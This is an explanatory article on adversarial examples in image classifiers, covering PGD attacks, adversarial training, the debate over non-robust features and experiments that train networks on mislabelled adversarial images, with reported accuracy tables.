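# Non-robust features and perceptually aligned gradients in adversarially trained models

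## Classifiers, input gradients and adversarial examples

Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has deliberately altered slightly to make a machine-learning model give a wrong answer. The best-known cases involve image classifiers, which assign a picture one label from a fixed list. In their conference tutorial *Adversarial Robustness*, Mądry and Kolter show a photograph that a neural network labels "pig" with 91% confidence. When they add a pattern of noise multiplied by 0.005, the network labels the result "airliner" with 99% confidence, although the two pictures look the same to a person.

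Two later findings changed how researchers think about this effect. In 2019 a group at MIT argued that many of these small alterations change patterns that people do not perceive but that help predict the labels of ordinary photographs. The group called these patterns non-robust features. The second finding concerns images that show how strongly each pixel of a picture affects a network's output. For ordinary networks these images mostly look like noise, but for networks trained to resist small alterations they often show the shape of the object. This property is called perceptually aligned gradients.

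### One loss, two gradients

A neural-network classifier is a function of its weights $\theta$, the (often millions of) numbers that training adjusts, and its input $x$, a picture represented as a list of numbers. Much of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32-pixel colour images in ten classes of animals and vehicles. Each pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so each image is a list of 3,072 numbers. The other common collection is ImageNet, which has much larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

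From $\theta$ and $x$ the network computes one score $z_k$ for each class $k$, and a function called the softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_c e^{z_c}}.$$

The network predicts the class with the highest probability. A loss function $L(\theta, x, y)$ measures how badly the network did on a picture $x$ whose correct label is $y$. The usual choice is the cross-entropy, $-\log p_y$, which is about 0.01 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 99% and about 4.6 when it gives that class 1%.

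The loss depends on both the weights and the picture, so it has a gradient with respect to each. Training uses the gradient with respect to the weights, $\nabla_\theta L$. This gradient gives the direction of change in the weights that raises the loss fastest, so for each batch of labelled pictures, training takes a small step in the opposite direction.

The input gradient, $\nabla_x L$, is the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. It measures how the loss would change if a pixel value were a little higher or lower while the weights stayed fixed. It has one entry per pixel value, so it can be displayed as an image. The name also applies when researchers differentiate a class score instead of the loss. *Adversarial Examples and Misclassification Attacks*, a set of MIT lecture notes by Mądry, Belyaeva and colleagues (2018), presents an attack as the same kind of problem as training,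 except that training searches over weights for a low loss, while an attack keeps the weights fixed and searches over small changes to the input for a high loss.

The same notes use a linear model to explain why small changes can add up to so much. Suppose the score is simply $w^\top x$, a weighted sum of the pixel values, and an attacker may move each value by at most $\varepsilon$. The best move is to push every value up where its weight is positive and down where it is negative. The score then changes by

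$$\varepsilon \sum_i |w_i| = \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1 .$$

If a linear score gives each of 3,072 pixel values a weight of plus or minus 0.01, and $\varepsilon$ is 0.03, changing one pixel by $\varepsilon$ shifts the score by only 0.0003. Changing every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the score by about 0.92. Changes of the same size with random signs mostly cancel and typically shift it by about 0.017, some 55 times less.

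A deep network is not linear, but it is approximately linear close to any given picture, and it shows the same contrast between random and well-chosen changes. In their review, *Optimism in the Face of Adversity*, Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) note that random noise must have very large variance to fool most networks, while some tiny, well-chosen change will fool them on virtually any picture. So the existence of adversarial examples does not mean that networks are easily fooled by noise in general.

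### Perturbation budgets

To say that a change is "small" one needs a way to measure it. Researchers write the change as a list of numbers $\delta$, the perturbation, and fix a perturbation budget $\varepsilon$, the largest size that $\delta$ may have. Two measures of size, or norms, account for most of the work:

$$\lVert \delta \rVert_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \lVert \delta \rVert_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}.$$

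The $L_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single value. A budget in this norm lets the attacker change every pixel, but only by a small amount. The $L_2$ norm is ordinary straight-line distance. A budget in this norm limits the overall change, which the attacker can concentrate in a few pixels or spread across many.

The most common $L_\infty$ budget for CIFAR-10 is 8/255. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually divide by 255 so that the values run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 is therefore eight steps on the original scale, about 3% of the range. If a pixel's red value is 120, the attacker can set it anywhere from 112 to 128, and can also change every other colour value in the image by up to eight steps.

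A budget in one norm has no simple equivalent in another. A perturbation that moves all 3,072 values by the full 8/255 has an $L_2$ length of about 1.74. An $L_2$ budget of 0.5, spread evenly, allows a change of only a little over 2/255 per value, but an attacker who changes only one value can move it through half its range. Papers on the same dataset also choose different budgets, so a claim that a network is robust means little without the norm and the $\varepsilon$.

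Both norms are fairly poor measures of whether two images look the same to a person. Shifting a photograph sideways by a pixel or two changes many pixel values by a lot, though the difference wouldn't matter to a viewer. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, list rotations, translations and smooth deformations among the alternatives, and say that the right set of allowed changes depends on the domain. Norm budgets remain the standard benchmark, largely because they are easy to state and compute with.

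### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack is projected gradient descent, or PGD. For an $L_\infty$ budget its update is

$$x^{(k+1)} = \Pi_\varepsilon\left( x^{(k)} + \alpha \, \mathrm{sign}\left( \nabla_x L(\theta, x^{(k)}, y) \right) \right),$$

where $x^{(k)}$ is the picture after $k$ steps, $\alpha$ is the step size and $\Pi_\varepsilon$ is the projection, the operation that returns the picture to within the budget. In practice the attack runs as follows.

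1. Start from the original picture, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the input gradient at the current picture.
3. Keep only the sign of each entry, and move each pixel value by $\alpha$ in that direction.
4. Wherever a value now lies more than $\varepsilon$ from its original, set it back to the edge of the allowed range. Do the same for any value below 0 or above 1.
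5. Go back to step 2, for a fixed number of rounds.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) uses typical settings, with $\varepsilon$ of 8/255, $\alpha$ of 2/255 and ten steps. In the earlier example of a red value of 120, if the gradient at that pixel stays positive, the value goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128, and a fifth step to 130 is clipped to 128. Four steps are enough to reach the limit, but the other six matter because the gradient changes as the image does, and a value at the limit may need to move back. With an $L_2$ budget, the attack rescales the whole gradient to length $\alpha$ instead of taking signs, and if the total perturbation is longer than $\varepsilon$, the attack shrinks it to that length.

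(The name is slightly confusing, since this version of the attack climbs the loss. It is descent on the negative of the loss.)

An older attack, the fast gradient sign method, takes a single step of size $\varepsilon$. It works well only if the gradient at the original image is a good guide to the loss throughout the neighbourhood, which it often is not. PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation either, because a deep network's loss can have many separate peaks within the budget. The case for trusting PGD is empirical. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the peaks it reached had very similar loss values.

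The attack as written only pushes the picture away from its correct label. In a targeted attack, the attacker chooses a wrong label, say "airliner", and steps in the direction that lowers the loss for that label. The formula then has the target class $t$ in place of $y$ and a minus sign in place of the plus. Targeted attacks matter for the argument over features because researchers can use them to ask whether a perturbation towards "airliner" has anything to do with airliners.

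### Adversarial training

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss small on unaltered pictures, drawn from the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. Its objective contains no attacker. In their lecture notes Mądry and colleagues conclude that the vulnerability of the resulting networks should not surprise anyone, because nobody asked for anything else. Adversarial training changes the objective:

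$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}} \left[ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \right].$$

The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the perturbation within the budget that gives the highest loss for the current weights. Training solves the outer minimum by choosing weights that make this worst-case loss small on average.

In each round of training, the program draws a batch of labelled pictures, runs PGD on each against the current network, and updates the weights on the perturbed pictures with their correct labels. The weight update treats the perturbation as a constant, even though changing the weights would also change which perturbation is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this under conditions that include convexity. Deep networks do not meet those conditions, but the method works in practice. Ten rounds of PGD add ten gradient computations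 to every weight update, and Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues estimate that the method takes up to fifty times as much computation as ordinary training.

A standard model is trained only to classify unaltered pictures correctly, while a robust model is trained to resist perturbations. Models are usually compared by robust accuracy, the share of test pictures that a model still classifies correctly after an attack within a stated budget. Real attacks only approximate the worst possible one, so a measured robust accuracy can be too high but never too low. Several proposed defences lost most of their apparent robustness under stronger attacks.

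### Bugs or features

Any explanation of adversarial examples also has to account for transfer. A perturbation computed using one network will often fool another, even one with a different architecture and a separately drawn training set. An attacker therefore does not need access to the target's weights. Transfer also suggests that the weakness is not specific to one network.

The MIT group's paper *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) claims that adversarial examples come from the model's sensitivity to patterns that generalise well. It contrasts this with the earlier view that they are aberrations caused by high-dimensional input spaces or chance fluctuations in the training data. Nakkiran presents the two hypotheses as two possible worlds, based on what the group had communicated.

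In the first world, adversarial examples are bugs. They exploit directions that are irrelevant to classifying real images, and they exist because classifiers behave badly on inputs that are not natural images. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas et al., 2019) gives a simplified example in which a classifier puts a large weight on some quantity $f(x)$ that is useless for predicting the class of new, natural images. An attacker can then control the classifier's prediction by making $f(x)$ slightly positive or slightly negative.

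Under the second explanation, the attacker changes features that help classify real images, which is why the model relies on them. A perturbation that makes the model label a dog as a cat then involves a pattern that predicts cats, even if people can't see it. Ilyas and colleagues point out that a tail or a pair of ears is no more natural to a classifier than any other equally predictive pattern. A model trained for accuracy will learn whatever patterns help it predict the label, including some so faint that a perturbation within the attacker's budget can reverse them.

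If adversarial examples are bugs, better training, for instance with less overfitting, might remove them without losing anything the model needs. If they are features, a more accurate model could be just as easy to fool, and making it robust requires stopping it from using information that helps it predict correctly. The transfer of adversarial examples between networks fits the feature account easily, since two networks trained on similar data will tend to find the same predictive patterns. It fits the bug account only if separately trained networks end up with the same quirks.

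Different adversarial examples can belong to different worlds. Engstrom and colleagues say they never meant to claim that adversarial examples cannot be bugs, and the dispute is largely about which kind the standard attacks find. The more general question is whether a successful attack reveals a flaw in what the network learned from its training data or a separate weakness that has little to do with how it classifies ordinary images. The gradients of robust models are relevant because, if resistance to attack comes with gradients that people can recognise, the network may have learned something closer to what people see.

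## What a non-robust feature is

The claim that adversarial examples exploit features depends on what counts as a feature. Ilyas and colleagues define a feature as any function $f$ that takes an input and returns one number. The number could be a measure of how furry the animal in a photograph looks, the brightness of one pixel, or a weighted sum of all 3,072 pixel values that nobody has a name for.

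### Useful, robust and non-robust features

The definitions cover a problem with two classes, with labels $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. Every feature is shifted and scaled so that over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$ it has mean zero and variance one:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[f(x)^2] = 1.$$

Without this step, multiplying a feature by ten would make it look ten times as informative. A feature is $\rho$-useful, for some $\rho > 0$, if

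$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\left[\, y \cdot f(x) \,\right] \ge \rho .$$

The product $y \cdot f(x)$ is positive whenever the feature has the same sign as the label. If the two classes are equally common, the average of this product is the correlation coefficient between the feature and the label, which cannot exceed 1. A feature for which this average is negative is just as informative, since $-f$ is then useful.

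A useful feature is robust, or more exactly $\gamma$-robustly useful for some $\gamma > 0$, if it stays correlated with the label when an attacker alters every input so as to spoil it:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\, \inf_{\lVert\delta\rVert \le \varepsilon} \, y \cdot f(x+\delta) \,\Big] \ge \gamma .$$

The infimum means the attacker picks the worst perturbation within the budget for each input separately. A useful, non-robust feature is $\rho$-useful for some $\rho$ clearly above zero but not $\gamma$-robustly useful for any $\gamma \ge 0$. Its correlation under attack is therefore negative, so the attacker can make it indicate the wrong class. Whether a feature counts as robust depends on the norm, the budget and the data.

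Ordinary training has no reason to prefer robust features. Ilyas and colleagues write a classifier as the sign of a weighted sum of features, $b + \sum_f w_f f(x)$. In a deep network these features are the outputs of the last layer before the class scores. The simplest loss that rewards agreement with the label is

$$-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\, y \cdot \Big( b + \sum_f w_f f(x) \Big) \Big] = -\,b\,\mathbb{E}[y] - \sum_f w_f \, \mathbb{E}[\, y \cdot f(x)\,].$$

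Each feature enters this loss only through its usefulness. If a robust and a non-robust feature both have a usefulness of 0.6, extra weight on either lowers the loss by the same amount, because nothing in the formula depends on the value of $f$ at $x + \delta$. Adversarial training puts a maximum over $\delta$ inside the expectation, and from then on that value matters. (Practical losses are more complicated, but the argument carries over to them.)

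### One strong feature and 900 weak ones

Tsipras and colleagues had earlier described a distribution simple enough to work through by hand. The label is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and the input consists of one strong feature and $d$ weak ones:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} +y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

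With $p = 0.95$, $d = 900$ and $\eta = 0.1$, the strong feature matches the label 95% of the time. Each weak feature follows a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on 0.1 for one class and −0.1 for the other. The two curves overlap almost completely, so the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only 54% of the time.

The average of the weak features is much more accurate. Its centre is still $0.1y$, but its standard deviation is only $1/\sqrt{900} = 1/30$. The centre is therefore three standard deviations from zero, and the sign of the average is right about 99.9% of the time. A classifier trained for accuracy will rely on the average and give the strong feature little weight.

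Now suppose an attacker has an $L_\infty$ budget of 0.2 and subtracts $0.2y$ from every weak feature. That is a small change next to each feature's own spread of 1. But all 900 changes go the same way, so the average moves by the full 0.2, from $0.1y$ to $-0.1y$, and its sign is now right about 0.1% of the time. The same budget can only move the strong feature from 1 to 0.8, or from −1 to −0.8. Its sign does not change, and it is still right 95% of the time. After scaling, the features have these values:

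| Feature | Sign correct, no attack | Sign correct, $\varepsilon = 0.2$ | Usefulness | Usefulness under attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strong feature | 95% | 95% | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| One weak feature | 54% | 46% | 0.10 | −0.10 |
| Average of 900 weak features | 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.95 | −0.95 |

The average is the more useful feature on ordinary data, and it is non-robust.

Subtracting $0.2y$ from each weak feature changes its distribution from $\mathcal{N}(0.1y, 1)$ to $\mathcal{N}(-0.1y, 1)$, which is its distribution in the other class. No test on these 900 features could therefore distinguish a perturbed member of one class from an ordinary member of the other. The same shift would also fool any other classifier that had learned to use the weak features, even if it was trained on a different sample. Tsipras and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples may transfer between real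 networks for a similar reason.

### The trade-off theorem

In this model no classifier can be both very accurate and robust. Tsipras and colleagues prove that if a classifier is wrong on a share $e$ of ordinary examples, then against an attacker with $\varepsilon \ge 2\eta$

$$\text{robust accuracy} \le \frac{p}{1-p}\, e .$$

For $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19. A classifier with 99% accuracy on ordinary examples has at most 19% robust accuracy, and one with 96% has at most 76%. For a classifier with 95% accuracy, the bound is also 95%, and a classifier that uses only the strong feature reaches this bound.

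The proof relies on inputs where the strong feature indicates one class and the weak features indicate the other. Suppose the strong feature is $+1$ and the weak features look like class $-1$. In ordinary data, this happens when the true label is $-1$ and the strong feature is wrong. Such mismatches make up 5% of examples, and an accurate classifier has to follow the weak features on them. Under attack, the same kind of input appears when the true label is $+1$, the strong feature is right and the attacker has shifted the weak features. This happens in 95% of examples, and the classifier should then follow the strong feature. Because the inputs are statistically identical, the classifier has to treat them the same way. For every percentage point of ordinary accuracy it loses by following the strong feature in a mismatch, it can gain at most 19 points under attack.

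More data would not make a classifier both accurate and robust in this model, because the theorem applies even to the best possible classifier, built with full knowledge of the distribution. Extra examples would only provide more evidence that the weak features are worth using. In a model that Schmidt and colleagues published in 2018, by contrast, a robust classifier needs many more examples than an accurate one, but enough data gives both accuracy and robustness.

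Adversarial training helps, within the bound. For slightly stronger weak features ($\eta \ge 4/\sqrt{d}$, or about 0.133 when $d = 900$), Tsipras and colleagues prove that a standard linear method, the soft-margin support vector machine, has over 99% ordinary accuracy and under 1% robust accuracy. The adversarially trained version gives the weak features no weight, and its ordinary and robust accuracy are both $p$.

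Linear classifiers trained to tell fives from sevens in MNIST, a collection of small images of handwritten digits, showed a similar pattern in real data. The standard classifier gave weight even to pixels that barely correlated with the label, while the adversarially trained one gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. A standard classifier given only the few best-correlated pixels was more robust than the adversarially trained one, and adding weaker pixels raised its accuracy and lowered its robustness. In a finite training set, however, some weak correlations are due to chance, and relying on them doesn't help a classifier on new images.

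### Whether the trade-off is inevitable

Data can contain non-robust features without forcing a trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Ilyas and colleagues give a two-dimensional example in which one coordinate is predictive but brittle, and many boundaries separate the classes perfectly. Training with any standard loss leads to a boundary that relies on the brittle coordinate, while adversarial training finds one that ignores it and is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust. Whether there is a trade-off depends on whether the robust features are sufficient on their own. In the 900-feature model they are not sufficient, because the only robust feature is wrong 5% of the time.

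Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that photographs are like the two-dimensional example. For every CIFAR-10 training image, they found the nearest training image of a different class. Even the closest pair was 0.212 apart in the $L_\infty$ norm, almost seven times the usual perturbation limit $\varepsilon$ of 0.031. If classes lie more than $2\varepsilon$ apart, a perturbation within this limit cannot move an image closer to another class than to its own, so a classifier that picks the nearest class is both accurate and robust. They conclude that the trade-off comes from current training methods, which generalise poorly. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network had about 93% robust accuracy on its training images and 44% on test images.

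The distances are weaker evidence than they seem, because a sample from the 900-feature model would pass the same test. Two independent draws of 900 numbers nearly always differ a lot somewhere. Among 50,000 examples from that model, the closest pair from opposite classes would typically be about 3 apart, roughly fifteen times the attacker's budget of 0.2, yet the theorem rules out a classifier that is both accurate and robust. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they measured samples, not the underlying distribution, and point out that the bell curves in the model overlap, so its classes are not truly separated. We can't determine from a finite collection of real photographs whether their classes are separated in that stricter sense.

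A third possibility is that an accurate and robust classifier exists but is more complex than the ones in use. Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, gives an example in which each of $n$ coordinates equals $+y$ with probability 0.51 and $-y$ with probability 0.49, and the attacker may move each by 0.5. For large $n$ the sign of the sum is almost always right, but the attacker can easily reverse it, and every other linear classifier is vulnerable too. A classifier that first rounds each coordinate to the nearer of $+1$ and $-1$ undoes the attack completely without losing accuracy. In a more extreme example, one coordinate encodes the label in a tiny value, and the other coordinates determine it only through a function that takes exponential time to compute. A standard classifier can read the label from the first coordinate, but an attacker can change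 that value, so a robust classifier has to compute the function.

### Non-robust twins

The rounding example also shows a weakness in the definition. The plain sum and the sum of rounded coordinates are equal on every possible data point, since the data contain only $+1$ and $-1$. They are equally useful, but only the sum of rounded coordinates is robust.

In a note to his reply to the MIT group, Nakkiran argues that every robust feature has a non-robust counterpart that agrees with it on the data distribution, and that every distribution has non-robust features in the defined sense. He therefore calls the definition "vacuous".

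Any robust feature $f$ of an image dataset has a useful, non-robust twin $f'$. Let $f'$ equal $f$ when every colour value in the image is a whole number, and $-f$ otherwise. Image files store colour values as whole numbers, so the two features agree on every image in the dataset, and $f'$ is exactly as useful as $f$. But an attacker who can add 0.5 to one colour value can switch $f'$ to $-f$. Since $f$ is robust, it still correlates with the correct label after that change, so $f'$ now correlates with the wrong one.

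No one would expect a network to learn $f'$. That is a reasonable defence of the research programme, but it means the definition is no longer a description of the data alone. The claim that a dataset contains useful non-robust features means almost nothing until one specifies which functions are being considered, in practice those that neural networks tend to learn.

### Goh's two constructions

A different problem appears even if one allows only very simple functions. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, considers linear features, which are weighted sums $a^\top x$ divided by their standard deviation. With $\Sigma$ for the covariance matrix of the (centred) pixel values, the correlation under attack splits into two parts:

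$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\varepsilon} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}[\,y \cdot f(x)\,] - \varepsilon\, \frac{\lVert a \rVert_*}{\sqrt{a^\top \Sigma a}} .$$

The first part is the feature's usefulness. The second is the damage an attacker can do, where $\lVert a \rVert_*$ is the $L_1$ norm of the weights for an $L_\infty$ attacker and the $L_2$ norm for an $L_2$ attacker. The damage is large when real images vary little along the direction $a$, because even a small push is then large compared with the usual differences between images.

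Goh computed both parts for the trucks and frogs in CIFAR-10, using the data's singular vectors, which are directions ordered by how much the images vary along them. Against an $L_2$ attacker, the directions with fine, rapidly changing patterns were less useful and less robust. No single direction was both clearly useful and brittle, so he combined directions to build features that were.

Goh built one useful, non-robust feature by pooling weak features, much as in the 900-feature model. He discarded every direction above a certain level of robustness and added up the rest, choosing each one's sign so that it agreed with the label. He considers this sum the closest to what the MIT group had in mind.

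He also mixed one robust, useful direction with a brittle one that was uncorrelated with the label. Suppose, for illustration, that the robust feature has a usefulness of 0.9, which falls to 0.7 under attack, and that the brittle feature has a usefulness of zero but an attacker can shift it by 5 standard deviations. If the two are uncorrelated, their sum divided by $\sqrt{2}$ has a usefulness of $0.9/\sqrt{2}$, or 0.64. Under attack this falls to $(0.7 - 5)/\sqrt{2}$, about −3.0. The mixture therefore meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature, although all of its usefulness comes from the robust feature and nearly all of the drop under attack comes from the brittle one.

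A network that relies on pooled weak features loses real information if it stops using them, whereas a network that relies on the contaminated feature could drop the brittle part and lose nothing, which is what people usually mean by fixing a bug. These cases support opposite conclusions about attacks, but both count as "features" under the definition, so the definition alone isn't enough to decide between the two accounts of adversarial examples.

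Engstrom and colleagues accept that their framework allows contaminated features, but argue that their experiments rule them out. They point to the fixed-target dataset, in which they perturbed each training image towards the next class in order and labelled it as that class. If the attack had worked through contaminated features, it would have changed only the useless brittle ingredient. The robust ingredient would still indicate the original class, which no longer matched the label, so a network trained on these images would do badly on ordinary ones. Such networks instead classify ordinary test images far better than chance.

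This is a good answer to the suggestion that every non-robust feature is contaminated, but it doesn't show that none are. A network could use both kinds, and the training would still succeed if the perturbations contained enough of the useful kind. So the reply establishes that attacks change some brittle patterns that do predict the label, but not how much of a given attack consists of them. It also leaves the definition unchanged, and both Goh and the MIT group describe finding a better one as an open problem. The group's reply to Nakkiran discusses his experiments but doesn't address the charge that the definition is vacuous.

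### Narrower definitions

Later work has mostly kept the formulas and restricted what they apply to. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) counts as features only the units in a trained network's last layer before the classifier. This rules out artificial twins unless a network has learned one, but a unit could still be contaminated in Goh's sense.

Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026), in *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images*, also start from features that a network has learned, but their informal wording describes a different attack. The original definition uses the perturbation that is worst for the feature itself, whereas theirs uses the one that most increases the whole network's loss. They call a feature non-robust if it correlates with a different class after that perturbation. A feature that an attacker could reverse, but that the strongest attack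 on the network does not change, would therefore be non-robust under the original definition but not under theirs.

Correlation is a crude measure because it compares only averages. *Nash Equilibria and Pitfalls of Adversarial Training in Adversarial Robustness Games* (2022) discusses an alternative definition, under which a feature is non-robust if a perturbation can make its whole distribution in one class close to its distribution in the other. Suppose the class averages of a feature are $2.1\varepsilon$ apart. An attacker who shifts each class by $\varepsilon$ towards the other leaves a gap of $0.1\varepsilon$. The feature keeps a small correlation with the label, so it counts as robust by this measure, although the two distributions now nearly coincide.

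In *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) take a measurement on each adversarial example instead of searching for individual features. They train four more networks that differ from the attacked one only in their random starting weights, and record how far the perturbation moves the average prediction of the four. They divide this by the typical difference between ordinary images of the two classes involved. A value of 1 means the other networks respond as they would to a real change of class, and a value near 0 means the perturbation exploits a quirk of the attacked network. The method assumes that what separately trained networks have in common comes from the data. If all of them shared a quirk that was useless on real images, for instance because they have the same architecture, the method would count it as a feature.

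## Training on mislabelled adversarial examples

Ilyas and colleagues ran an experiment to find out whether attacks change patterns that predict real labels, since the answer depends on the networks and the data. They trained a network only on adversarial examples, each labelled with the class the attack had targeted, then tested it on ordinary, correctly labelled photographs. If the perturbations contained nothing useful, the network should have done no better than guessing.

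### One photograph of a dog

The CIFAR-10 version of the experiment has six steps.

1. Train a standard network on the 50,000 training images with their correct labels. The group used a ResNet-50, a common architecture for image classifiers.
2. Choose a target class for each training image.
3. Perturb the image towards that class with a targeted PGD attack on the trained network, using 100 steps and an $L_2$ budget of 0.5.
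4. Save the perturbed image with the target class as its label.
5. Train a new network, from random starting weights, on the saved images alone.
6. Test the new network on unaltered test images with correct labels.

The group built two datasets this way. For the random-target dataset, they drew each target from all ten classes with equal probability. About one image in ten therefore keeps its original label, and the labels are statistically independent of what the images show. For the fixed-target dataset, they used the next class in CIFAR-10's list as the target, so cats are labelled "deer", dogs are labelled "frog", and trucks, the last class, are labelled "airplane".

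In the fixed-target dataset, the attack changes the colour values of a dog photograph by about two steps out of 255 on average, and the first network now classifies it as a frog. A person still sees a dog. The new network trains on this picture and every other dog picture in the training set with the label "frog", and it never sees a picture of a frog with that label. It is then tested on unaltered photographs of frogs. If it answers "frog" more often than chance, the perturbations on the dog pictures must have had something in common with real frogs.

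The fixed-target dataset is the stricter test because a network can fit its training data more easily by ignoring the perturbations. The visible content predicts the label perfectly, so a network could get every training example right by learning to call dogs "frog" and cats "deer", but it would then get almost everything wrong on the test set. To score above chance, a network has to give more weight to the perturbation than to the visible content. In the random-target dataset, the visible content doesn't predict the label, so the perturbation doesn't have to outweigh it.

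### Accuracy on ordinary images

The group ran the same experiment on Restricted ImageNet, a subset of ImageNet sorted into nine broad groups such as dogs, birds and insects, with an $L_2$ budget of 3. The new networks had these accuracies on unaltered test images:

| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original images, correct labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Random-target dataset | 63.3% | 87.9% |
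| Fixed-target dataset | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The baseline for Restricted ImageNet is less clear, because 118 of its 203 ImageNet classes are dogs. Unless the test set is rebalanced, a classifier that always answers "dog" would be right about 58% of the time. This makes the CIFAR-10 figures easier to interpret, although training on either altered dataset wouldn't lead a network to always answer "dog", since most of the dog images in them have other labels.

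Ilyas and colleagues also tested the fixed-target CIFAR-10 network on shifted labels, counting "frog" as the right answer for a dog. The network scored 16.2% on these labels and 43.7% on the true ones, so it had learned a little from the visible content but much more from the perturbations.

A further control used the same images and labelling rule but attacked an adversarially trained network. Such a network rarely changes its prediction within the perturbation budget, so the perturbations should contain few patterns that predict the target class. A network trained on this fixed-target dataset scored 5.8% on the true labels and 65.5% on the shifted ones, under which a dog is labelled "frog". This is good evidence that the 43.7% comes from the changes that attacking a standard network makes to the images, not from an accident of the labelling.

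The group also ruled out overfitting to the test set. Researchers have reused the CIFAR-10 test images for years, so their choices may have become fitted to those images. On CIFAR-10.1, a newer, separately collected test set, the fixed-target network scored 44% and the random-target network 55%.

### Faint robust features

In *Robust Feature Leakage*, Goh (2019) raised the possibility that the new networks learn partly from robust features. An attack can't reverse a robust feature but can push it slightly towards the target class. When the labels are random, a slight push is enough to make the feature informative.

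Engstrom and colleagues illustrate this with a feature that equals 1 for cats and −1 for dogs, which an attacker can change by 0.1. In a random-target dataset, half of the pictures labelled "cat" are cats, with a value of 1.1, and half are dogs, with a value of −0.9. Their average is 0.1, while the average for pictures labelled "dog" is −0.1. A network can therefore learn that higher values mean "cat", which is also true of real pictures. In a fixed-target dataset, every picture labelled "cat" is a dog with a value of −0.9, and every picture labelled "dog" is a cat with a value of 0.9. Higher values now go with the label "dog", the reverse of real pictures, so a network that uses the feature will do worse on the test.

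To measure the leakage, Goh took the ten features, one for each class, of a robust linear classifier trained on CIFAR-10. Because the features are linear, he could calculate exactly how much damage a perturbation with an $L_2$ norm of at most 0.25 could do, and so certify that they were robust. He then trained a linear classifier on these features alone. It scored 23.5% on ordinary test images when trained on the random-target dataset, and 6.81%, which is below chance, when trained on the fixed-target dataset.

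Goh describes the first result as at least 23.5 points out of 88. But the 88% appears to be the Restricted ImageNet figure, and his test used CIFAR-10, where the network trained on the random-target dataset scored 63.3%. Guessing would score 10%, so the robust features could account for 13.5 of the 53.3 points above chance, or about a quarter. Goh calls his figure a weak lower bound, since nonlinear robust features might leak more. His result shows that information from robust features was available to the networks in the original experiment, but it doesn't show that they used it.

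Goh and the MIT group agree that the random-target accuracy is an unreliable measure of how much non-robust features contribute. They also agree that leakage can't explain the fixed-target accuracy, because in that case the robust features lead to the wrong answer. Goh concludes that non-robust features plausibly account for most of the fixed-target accuracy.

*Investigating Human-Identifiable Features Hidden in Adversarial Perturbations* (2023) proposes that the perturbations contain features of the target class that people can identify, which would partly explain the experiment. This would contradict the idea that non-robust features are incomprehensible to people, but it is compatible with the claim that attacks change useful features. A pattern that people can identify may still be faint enough for an attacker to reverse.

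### Replications on other data and with other attacks

Crawford and colleagues repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment in 2026, starting from a network with 94.1% accuracy. Training on their random-target dataset gave 62.0% accuracy, close to the original result. Training on their fixed-target dataset gave 33.4%, about ten percentage points below the original but still more than three times chance.

Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki (2024), in *Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations*, tried three kinds of attack on CIFAR-10, the MNIST digits and Fashion-MNIST, which contains small greyscale pictures of clothing. The $L_0$ attack changes only a few pixels, but can change them a lot. For the random-target datasets, they chose each image's new label from the nine wrong classes.

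| Attack and dataset type | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $L_2$, random-target | 92.9% | 54.8% | 77.1% |
| $L_2$, fixed-target | 38.4% | 25.1% | 42.8% |
| $L_\infty$, random-target | 89.1% | 61.4% | 77.2% |
| $L_\infty$, fixed-target | 10.3% | 22.9% | 51.5% |
| $L_0$, random-target | 28.4% | 10.5% | 54.9% |
| $L_0$, fixed-target | 0.7% | 1.3% | 16.8% |

The CIFAR-10 results hold up well, and the $L_\infty$ fixed-target figure is higher than the original $L_2$ one. But the outcome depends on the data and the attack. On MNIST, accuracy with $L_\infty$ perturbations falls from 89.1% to 10.3% when the network can use the visible digit instead. With $L_0$ perturbations it is only 0.7%, far below chance, presumably because the network learned the shifted labels from the digits. So a network that can learn from perturbations when nothing else is available may ignore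 them when the image contains a clearer signal.

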